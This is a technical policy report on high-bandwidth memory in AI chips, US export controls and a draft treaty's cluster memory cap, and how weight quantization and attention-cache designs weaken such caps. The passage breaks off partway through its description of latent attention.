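# Memory-saving algorithms and how fast they weaken limits on AI hardware memory

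## What fills an AI chip's memory and which rules limit it

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Nearly every AI chip in a large data centre reads the numbers it multiplies from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Memory capacity is how many bytes this memory can hold, in gigabytes (GB), and memory bandwidth is how many bytes the processor can read from it or write to it per second, in GB/s.

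Governments and researchers have put both figures into rules about AI. A memory cap limits the memory capacity or bandwidth of AI hardware. A compute cap limits either the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model or the number per second that the hardware can perform. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication.

A cap on memory or compute stays fixed while developers' methods improve. A developer who learns to fit the same model into half the memory can do twice as much under the same memory cap, and one who learns to train it with half the operations gains in the same way under a compute cap. How fast memory caps weaken, and whether they weaken faster than compute caps, depends on what the memory holds.

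### How high-bandwidth memory works

Ordinary computer memory sits on separate chips and connects to the processor through a fairly narrow channel across the circuit board. HBM makers instead stack eight or twelve thin memory dies (pieces of silicon circuitry) on a base die and run tiny vertical wires through the stack. The stack and the processor sit together on a small slab that allows far denser wiring than a circuit board does. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports more than a thousand wires between the processor and a single HBM3E stack.

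None of those wires has to be especially fast, because there are so many of them. The next standard, HBM4, provides 2,048 data wires and up to 64 GB per stack, according to HotHardware's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Spec With A Key Upgrade For Memory Manufacturers*. If each wire carries 9.8 billion bits a second, the stack delivers about 2,500 GB/s.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares an AI chip to a factory in which the processor is the workers and HBM is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. Capacity is the size of the stockroom and bandwidth is the speed of the belt, and a factory can be short of either. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that several rules use as a reference point, has 80 GB of HBM and reads it at about 3,000 GB/s. The later GB200 has 192 GB at 8,000 GB/s. There is limited room for more HBM because the stacks have to sit along the processor's edge, and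 Patel and colleagues explain that other connections already take up two of the four edges.

Processors have long outpaced their memory, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an obvious thing to regulate because, by AI Frontiers' count, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of production, and the memory makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

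### Training a model, running it, and what each keeps in memory

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have improved them. Running the model, called inference, does not change the weights. The model takes in a prompt and produces its answer one token at a time.

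The two activities fill the memory with different things:

- **Weights.** Both activities need them.
- **Key-value (KV) cache.** To produce a new token, a language model compares it with all the text so far. The chip keeps a record of that earlier text so that it does not have to work everything out again for each token. This belongs to running a model.
- **Activations.** These are the intermediate results of a calculation. A chip that is running a model can throw most of them away at once, but in training it keeps them until it has computed the gradients.
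- **Gradients.** Training produces one of these per weight: a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the predictions.
- **Optimizer state.** Most training methods also keep running averages of past gradients for every weight, which steady the adjustments.

The weights are the easiest to calculate:

> weight bytes = parameters × bytes per parameter

Models usually start at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. One H100 cannot hold that, so the operator has to split the model across at least two.

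The KV cache takes a little more explaining. A model consists of layers that process the text one after another, and each layer has several attention heads, which do the comparing with earlier text. For every token, each key-value head stores two lists of numbers: a key, against which later tokens are matched, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The length of each list is the head dimension. So:

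> cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

In a model with about 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 64 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, each token adds 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 million bytes, to a cache stored in 16-bit numbers. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs a cache of 262 GB, nearly twice the size of the weights. Simultaneous users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

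Bandwidth comes in when the model starts to write. Patel and colleagues describe the cycle: for each new token, the chip reads the weights and the entire cache out of HBM, does its arithmetic, and appends a fresh key and value to the cache. The chip cannot finish a token before it has read everything the token requires, which puts a ceiling on the speed that a single user can get:

> tokens per second, at most = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

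A server with eight H100s has a combined bandwidth of about 24,000 GB/s. If it runs the 70-billion-parameter model for one user with a short prompt, it reads 140 GB per token and can produce at most about 171 tokens a second. Late in the 100,000-token conversation it reads 402 GB per token, and the ceiling drops to 60. (Real systems fall short of these figures, since the eight chips also lose time exchanging results with one another.)

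If arithmetic were the only limit, the server could write some 56,000 tokens a second, more than 300 times the bandwidth ceiling. One token takes roughly two operations per weight, here 140 billion, and eight H100s can together perform about 7,900 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With a single user, then, the processors spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory. Operators partly get around this by serving many users together, because one read of the weights can produce a token for each user, but the chip must still read each user's cache separately. The bandwidth ceiling does not apply to reading the prompt, because the model can process the prompt's tokens together in a single pass.

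Training needs more memory. A standard set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, eight times as much as 16-bit weights alone. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 1,120 GB, or fourteen H100s, plus memory for activations, which depends on how much text the model processes in each step.

### The American limits on memory

US export controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and at first covered the processors. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended them to HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule requires a licence to send HBM to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo if the memory's bandwidth, divided by the area of the stack or package, exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre.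 All HBM then in production exceeded that figure. The Bureau chose bandwidth per area over plain bandwidth so that the control would also cover smaller stacks used in larger numbers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for restricting HBM. First, faster processors need matching increases in memory capacity and bandwidth, or part of their processing power goes unused. Second, China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM, so withholding it would slow the country's attempt to build its own industry. The rule therefore applies to HBM shipped as a separate component. Once a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor, the Bureau judges the finished chip under the rules for processors.

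The February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies based in the United States or certain allied countries to ship HBM with less than 3.3 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre without an individual licence. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, the seller must send it straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip must stay within the limits for processors.

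A limit on the memory bandwidth of whole AI chips followed in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had applied a presumption of denial to advanced AI chips bound for China, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Chips over either limit still face the presumption of denial.

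HBM is a type of DRAM, and "total" here covers both the HBM inside the package and ordinary memory chips outside it. Memory that the processor reaches over a network link does not count if its traffic is already included in the chip's interconnect bandwidth, which is a separate figure. TPP measures arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The compute limit is about a third above the H100's TPP of 15,824, and the bandwidth limit is a little more than twice the H100's bandwidth. The GB200, at 8,000 GB/s, exceeds the bandwidth limit. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from IAPS, a think tank critical of the policy, explains that bandwidth was chosen as a second measure because higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and get more use out of each processor.

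The January rule limits how fast a chip can read its memory, but not how much memory it can have. Applicants must still report how much memory the chip's package contains, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the figure. A single chip at the 6,500 GB/s limit, with enough memory for the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example, could generate at most about 46 tokens a second for one user. If the developer finds a way to read half as many bytes per token, that maximum doubles.

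Since the limit applies to each chip separately, a buyer could in principle make up for it by buying more chips. A separate condition restricts this by capping exports of a given chip model to China and Macau at half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau measures this quota in TPP, not in bytes. IAPS estimates the initial quota at up to 900,000 H200-equivalents.

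The Bureau of Industry and Security added a compute cap to its export controls in November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres abroad that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The threshold does not include memory, and the new control does not cover HBM sold as a component.

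### A proposed limit on the memory of whole clusters

A limit on total capacity exists so far only as a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the limit as part of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition. No government has adopted the text, and its drafters call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

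The draft would require countries to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either arithmetic speed or accelerator memory. The memory cap is therefore 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between their housings that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the drafters expect few hobbyists to exceed either limit.

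The memory and compute limits allow the same number of H100s, but different numbers of other chips. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory, so ten H200s exceed the memory limit, while it takes seventeen to exceed the compute limit.

The draft also caps training itself, and the memory clause is there to support those caps. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues set the size of the unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, to fit these thresholds. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, those chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

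They put little weight on it, though. In their notes on the definitions, they write that the speed of operations is the most relevant property of a chip, and that HBM and other features matter less, though they do matter for training. A parallel treaty text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits the clause. Its *Article II* defines a covered cluster by computing capacity alone, again with 16 H100-equivalents as the limit.

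Under the draft, when inspectors count the FLOP of a training run, they treat an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. Using shorter numbers therefore doesn't weaken the training thresholds, but it does weaken the memory limit, because a gigabyte holds twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones.

### What fits into 1,280 GB

The draft's memory limit is a convenient test case because it is set in bytes. Suppose a developer has 1,280 GB and uses no memory-saving methods.

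For running a model with 16-bit weights, the limit is 1,280 GB ÷ 2 bytes = 640 billion parameters. For training at 16 bytes per parameter, it is 80 billion. Both figures are somewhat high because they leave no room for a KV cache when running the model or for activations when training it. Loading the weights of the earlier 70-billion-parameter model leaves 1,140 GB, enough cache for about 435,000 tokens, or four conversations of 100,000 tokens each.

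The 640-billion-parameter model would also be slow. Sixteen H100s have a combined bandwidth of 48,000 GB/s, so if they must read all 1,280 GB of weights for every token, a single user gets at most 37.5 tokens a second. Adding H100s would not raise this limit if the developer filled them with more weights, because each chip would still take the same time to read its own 80 GB.

### Measuring how fast a cap weakens

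Cap decay is how much more can be done under a fixed cap each year, expressed as a factor. A decay of 1 means the cap is as restrictive as it was the year before. If running a model of a given ability takes half as much memory this year as it did last year, a memory cap has a decay of 2. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to compute in their case for restricting research. They argue that if the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year, so does the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch.

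Researchers often state such trends as a doubling time (or, for a shrinking requirement, a halving time, which works the same way). With the doubling time in months, the conversion is:

> yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time)

A doubling time of twelve months gives a factor of 2 per year, six months gives 4, and two years gives about 1.4. The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so a factor of 3 per year corresponds to about 7.6 months. The factors multiply from year to year, so at a steady decay of 2 per year, a 1,280 GB cluster could do after three years what would have taken 10,240 GB at the start. With a decay of 3 per year, the same cluster would match 34,560 GB.

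However, a steady rate is an assumption that may not hold for memory. A method that cuts memory use to a quarter is a one-time gain. If developers take four years to adopt it, the cap decays by a factor of about 1.4 per year over that time, then stops decaying unless another method appears.

The effect of a memory cap also depends on whether "what can be done" means the number of parameters that fit, the number of users a cluster can serve, the speed each user gets, or the ability of the best model that runs at all. A given method may improve one of these without improving the others. For instance, compressing the KV cache makes room for more users but does not help a developer whose weights do not fit. Estimates for compute caps mostly hold the model's ability fixed and measure how many operations it takes to reach it. A comparable estimate for memory would measure how many gigabytes the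 same ability takes.

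## Compression experiments on model weights

The most direct way to fit a larger model into the same memory is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. The number of weights stays the same, so the memory saving is easy to calculate in advance. But each weight becomes less exact, and the resulting loss in model quality is harder to predict, so developers have had to measure it by experiment.

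### Rounding a block of weights

Sixteen bits can take 65,536 different values, and four bits only 16. Most weights are small fractions, so rounding them straight to whole numbers would turn nearly all of them into zero. A quantization program instead takes a block of neighbouring weights and divides them all by a common scale, chosen so that the largest weight lands on the largest number the format offers. For 4-bit whole numbers from −7 to 7, the rule in the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) works out as:

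> scale = largest absolute weight in the block ÷ 7
>
> stored number = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number
>
> restored weight = stored number × scale

The table applies this to eight weights. The left half shows an ordinary block, with a scale of 0.1. In the right half, the fourth weight is 4.20 instead of 0.70, which raises the scale to 0.6.

| Weight | Stored | Restored | Error | Stored (outlier) | Restored (outlier) | Error (outlier) |
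|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | 0.03 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.27 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 or 4.20 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 4.2 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.44 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| −0.58 | −6 | −0.6 | 0.02 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.26 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

In the ordinary block, the average error is 0.024, and no error can exceed 0.05, half the scale. The outlier makes the scale six times as large, and the average error grows almost sixfold, to 0.139. Four of the seven ordinary weights round to zero.

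Shrinking the outlier would reduce the rounding error in neighbouring weights, but models depend heavily on such extreme values, according to the survey. Engineers mostly use smaller blocks instead, so that an outlier affects fewer weights, or mix the numbers in each block before rounding them. A Hadamard transform does this mixing by replacing the numbers with sums and differences of all of them, which spreads the outlier over the whole block. The program can reverse the transform exactly afterwards. In the survey's example of a sixteen-weight block with one outlier, the transform reduces the largest value from 3.7 times the typical size to 1.9 times.

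Smaller blocks cost memory, because every block has to store its scale:

> bits per weight = bits per stored number + bits per scale ÷ weights per block

Two 4-bit formats dominate in current AI chips. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 weights an 8-bit scale, so it takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, uses blocks of 16 and takes 4.5 bits per weight. Both store the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, which lie closer together near zero. MXFP4's scales must be powers of two, while NVFP4's can take values in between. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports consistently better training results with the finer scales and smaller blocks.

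Developers also leave some parts of a model at higher precision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a model with 116.8 billion parameters, over 90% of them in MXFP4. The file is 60.8 GiB, or about 65 GB, which comes to 4.5 bits per parameter. The "4-bit" model is therefore 3.6 times smaller than a 16-bit version would be, not four times.

### Rounding after training, or training with rounding in view

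The cheapest approach is to round a finished model, called post-training quantization. Simple rounding treats each weight on its own. GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds the weights one after another and shifts the ones it has not yet reached to make up for the error. Suppose two inputs to a layer are always equal. If rounding raises the first weight by 0.03, GPTQ can lower the second by 0.03, and the layer's output does not change at all. Real inputs are only partly alike, so the program runs some sample text through the model and measures how alike they are. When it rounds weight q, the best correction is:

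> change to the weights = −(w − rounded w) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × column q of H⁻¹

Here w is the original value of weight q, and H is a table of how strongly each pair of inputs tends to be large together. AWQ, from 2023, also uses sample text, but uses it to find and protect the weights that matter most to the output, according to *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026). Neither method trains the model further.

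If a quantized model performs too poorly, developers turn to quantization-aware training. At each training step, the program rounds the weights before using them, so the model's predictions include the effect of rounding. It then applies the gradients to an unrounded copy of the weights. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the program computes gradients as if the rounding step were absent. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work once rounded.

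Meta's *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model for phones that got much worse under post-training quantization to 4 bits. Its developers instead used quantization-aware training, which took only about 5% of the original training budget and cut the file from 2.2 GB to 590 MB.

Quantization-aware training makes the finished model smaller but does not make training cheaper. For that, the chips have to multiply numbers with fewer bits when computing both gradients and predictions. *Attn-QAT* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from December 2024, showed that 8 bits were enough for much of this work at the frontier. Methods for training in 4 bits took longer to develop.

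### How much a model loses when developers compress it afterwards

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions between 3 and 16 bits and then compressed them further. Most had between 30 and 220 million parameters. The researchers measured loss, the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token, which training tries to reduce. For models trained at 16 bits, compression raised it by roughly:

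> added loss = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the number of bits left per weight, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The damage grows exponentially as P falls. Since a and b are similar, it also depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. A heavily trained model therefore loses more, perhaps because each weight holds more information. Kumar and colleagues also found a point past which further training makes the compressed model worse.

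That matters because developers train small models on very large amounts of text. Kumar and colleagues say Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, twice as many as they used for their own most heavily trained models.

Later results from much larger models fit the pattern. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of open models. In a common 4-bit file format, the 32-billion-parameter model scored at least as well as its 16-bit original. The 7-billion one lost 2.1 points on benchmarks, the 3.7-billion one 6.9 and the 0.9-billion one 5.3. With the largest, at 375 billion parameters, storing the weights in 4 bits cost nothing measurable. Its average on three tests fell by 0.74 points only when the developers rounded the activations to 4 bits as well. (They released that version anyway, because Nvidia's chips can do 4-bit arithmetic only if both numbers in a multiplication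 have 4 bits.)

The comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training per parameter. If a family's models were all trained on similar amounts of text, the smallest had the most training per parameter, and the formula predicts that compression degrades them most for both reasons. Under either explanation, the large models that memory caps are meant to restrain are the ones that compress best.

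The performance of 8-billion-parameter models drops steeply below 4 bits per weight. *StrataFlux* (2026) reports results in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose from 10.3 at 16 bits to 10.9 with 3-bit weights and 16.0 with 2-bit weights. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 12.9, 13.4 and 16.6. Both compressed versions of each model also had a 4-bit KV cache, so the jump between 3 and 2 bits comes from the weights.

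Very large models can be compressed further. *GSQ* (2026) describes cutting most of the weights in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, from 4 bits to 2. The compressed model scored close to the original on competition mathematics and slightly higher on a coding test, but its score dropped on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because the sample text that guided the rounding was mostly mathematics and code. When they used more varied text on the successor model, the gap was much smaller. They also found that compression did more damage at the longest contexts, which ordinary benchmarks would not reveal.

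### Training in 4 bits

Kumar and colleagues also asked how few bits a developer should use during training itself. They found that low precision acts like a loss of parameters:

> effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/c))³

The term is cubed because the weights, activations and attention cache all use P bits, and low precision in each one makes the model worse. Fewer bits also mean that each operation takes less compute, so the best precision is a compromise, which they put at 7 to 8 bits. They predicted that four-bit training would need disproportionately larger models to reach the same loss.

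That forecast has held up poorly. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in 4 bits (NVFP4) and once in 8 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit training for models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD, 2026) did the same for a 20-billion-parameter model. The largest case so far is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion parameters.

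| Model size | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss from 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% near the end |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |
| 20 billion | about 2 billion | 16-bit | 0.2% |
| 550 billion | 20 trillion | 16-bit branches | under 0.4% on average |

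The differences on benchmarks are small. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit version. It was slightly better at mathematics on average and nearly three points worse at coding, a gap Nvidia suspects is noise.

Some of these runs are stronger evidence than others. AMD's model had been trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of different 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion. Nemotron 3 Ultra has no counterpart trained entirely in 16 bits. Instead, Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits, and compared their losses with those of the original run. The initial gap was 0.27%, 0.28% and 0.25%, so at least it was not widening as training went on. The 12-billion-parameter model was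 trained on over 800 tokens per parameter, so 4-bit training evidently works for heavily trained models too.

The forecast failed partly because Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to whole-number formats, and they had already noticed that 4-bit floating-point numbers behaved differently. Besides shortening the numbers, the newer methods use small blocks and Hadamard transforms. They round gradients up or down at random, with odds that make the errors cancel on average. For example, if the nearest permitted values are 0 and 0.5, a gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five, whereas ordinary rounding would always make it 0. They also keep about 15% of the layers at higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

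However, 4-bit training does little to weaken a memory cap. Nvidia's method still keeps the main copy of the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state in 32-bit numbers. With the usual two running averages per weight, that is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 bytes per parameter, the same as in the standard set-up, so a cluster with 1,280 GB can still train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. The benefit is faster arithmetic, since a GB200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones.

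### One-bit and ternary models

Some researchers have gone much further and trained models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying by such a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it. *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) explains that a choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. A program can get close to that by packing five weights into one byte, or 1.6 bits each, since five weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and a byte can represent 256. People often call these models "1-bit", though a true one-bit weight would have only two values.

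The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) presents a model with 2 billion ternary parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, that performs about as well as leading open models of similar size. Those models used different training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ternary weights. Ternary weights also do not save memory during training, because training updates a more precise copy of the weights.

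Ternary models are also still small. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) mentions Maple, a 2026 reasoning model from DeepGrove that has 20 billion parameters and is less than a hundredth the size of the largest open 4-bit model.

### Models that come in 4-bit form

Several developers now release their models with weights already in 4-bit form. Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into "experts" and use only a few experts for each token. The experts take up most of the memory, so developers compress those.

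OpenAI accounted for rounding in the final stages of training gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did the same for Kimi K2 Thinking later that year. The company explained in its announcement that post-training quantization often hurts reasoning models badly because they write such long answers, and reported that the 4-bit version runs about twice as fast. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the download was 594 GB, against 1.03 TB for the earlier Kimi K2, though both have a trillion parameters.

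DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same approach for the experts in that model, the larger version of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek kept 4-bit experts in a later release, V4.1-Flash, according to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026). Kimi began quantization-aware training of K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, at the first stage after pretraining. Nvidia also pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in 4 bits, which is unusual, and released it in both 4-bit and 16-bit versions.

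It is hard to say how much quality the others lost. Kimi, for example, ran all of K2 Thinking's benchmarks on the 4-bit version and published no 16-bit scores for comparison. Still, it seems unlikely that the developers would have accepted a large loss in their flagship open models.

The table compares these models with the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 GB. The 4-bit sizes for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 are minimum estimates, calculated at 4.25 bits for every weight.

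| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights in 4-bit form | Fits in 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 65 GB | either way |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 594 GB | only in 4-bit form |
| DeepSeek V4 (larger version) | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | at least 850 GB | only in 4-bit form |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | at least 1,490 GB | no |

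### The same memory with 4-bit weights

At 16 bits, 1,280 GB holds 640 billion parameters. In MXFP4 it holds 2.4 trillion, and at 1.6 bits it would hold 6.4 trillion. A developer who needs only 640 billion parameters could instead use MXFP4 to run the model on fewer chips or to run it faster. The weights would shrink to 340 GB, which fits on five H100s, well below the sixteen that would bring a cluster under inspection. Spread over all sixteen, the model could produce up to 141 tokens a second for one user, instead of 37.5 at 16 bits. A larger model that filled the memory would still be limited to 37.5.

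A single chip shows the effect on a bandwidth limit. The H200, which qualifies under the January 2026 export rule, reads its 141 GB of memory at 4,800 GB/s. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the most that one user can get is:

> at 16 bits: 4,800 ÷ 140 GB = about 34 tokens a second
>
> at 4 bits: 4,800 ÷ 35 GB = about 137 tokens a second

The block scales in MXFP4 bring the second figure down to 129. A chip at the rule's limit of 6,500 GB/s would go from 46 tokens a second to 186. The H200 cannot do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, but this hardly matters here. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank study, explains that such chips can store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8.

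Quantizing the weights also frees memory for the cache. At 16 bits, the weights leave 1 GB free on the H200, enough to cache fewer than 400 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter design described earlier. At 4 bits, they leave 106 GB, enough for about 40,000 tokens. But quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the cache. By the end of a 40,000-token conversation, the chip reads 35 GB of weights and 105 GB of cache for each new token, which brings its maximum speed back down to 34 tokens a second.

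Each halving of the bits per weight also frees less memory than the one before. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), eight of Nvidia's B300 chips running a large model had room for a cache of 11.7 million tokens with 16-bit weights, 17.3 million with 8-bit weights, and 19.1 million with 4-bit weights.

A developer can make each halving only once. Someone who starts with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, whose experts are already at 4 bits, can't repeat the steps from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4. Replacing every weight with a ternary one would reduce memory by a further factor of about 2.7 from 4.25 bits per weight. Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, and the limits on how much information a parameter can hold may stop developers sooner.

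## Model designs that need a smaller attention cache

The largest savings in key-value (KV) cache memory have come from changing attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier text, so that the cache holds fewer numbers. Developers can also store those numbers in fewer bits, but quantizing only the model's weights does not shrink the cache.

### Why a language model keeps keys and values

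Besides a key and a value, each attention head calculates a third list of numbers for every token, the query. The head compares the new token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values in those proportions:

> score of token j = (query of the new token · key of token j) ÷ √(head dimension)
>
> share of token j = e^(score of j) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far
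>
> output = sum of share × value over all tokens so far

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Each token is compared only with itself and earlier tokens, so later text never changes its key or value. The chip can calculate both once and store them. It can discard the query immediately, since the query isn't used to process later tokens.

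Each new token therefore adds the same amount to the cache, and each conversation needs a cache of its own. (The exception is a shared opening, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, which an operator can cache once for everybody.)

Reading the cache takes up most of attention's running time. With ordinary attention, the chip uses each 16-bit number from the cache for one multiplication and one addition, which works out to one operation per byte. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, according to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025). A design that stores fewer numbers and uses each one for more operations therefore saves time as well as memory, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

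### Sharing keys and values between heads

The simplest change is to let several heads use the same keys and values. In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, each head has its own query, but all the heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. A model with 64 heads per layer then needs a cache 64 times smaller. Grouped-query attention, from 2023, is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a key and a value.

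The 70-billion-parameter example in the earlier sections had 64 key-value heads, with no sharing, and added 2.6 million bytes to the cache per token. With grouped-query attention and eight groups, it would add 328,000 bytes per token, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take 33 GB instead of 262 GB. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same per-token figure for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model from 2024, so the earlier example overstates what large models of that time needed.

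In the bandwidth example, using eight groups reduces the cache that an H200 reads for each new token from 105 GB to 13 GB when it is 40,000 tokens into a conversation. With 4-bit weights, this reduction raises its maximum speed from 34 tokens a second to about 100.

Sharing key-value heads does lower quality somewhat. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) compares versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different numbers of key-value heads. Going from eight heads to two cut the cache to a quarter of its size and lowered the average benchmark score from 54.1 to 53.1. That loss is tolerable, but it gives developers a reason not to go down to a single shared head.

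### Storing one latent vector per token

DeepSeek-V2, a 236-billion-parameter model from May 2024, uses multi-head latent attention, which gives every head its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form.

There is a lot to compress. DeepSeek's models of this generation have 128 heads with a head dimension of 128, so full attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. In DeepSeek-V3, the model would calculate all of these from an internal list of only about 7,000 numbers, so they can't all be independent of one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps:

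1. A learned matrix, the down-projection, turns the token's internal list into a latent vector of 512 numbers. The chip stores this vector.
2. Two more learned matrices, the up-projections, expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads.
3. Each head then works as usual.

Training adjusts these matrices together with the rest of the model, so the model learns which information is worth keeping.

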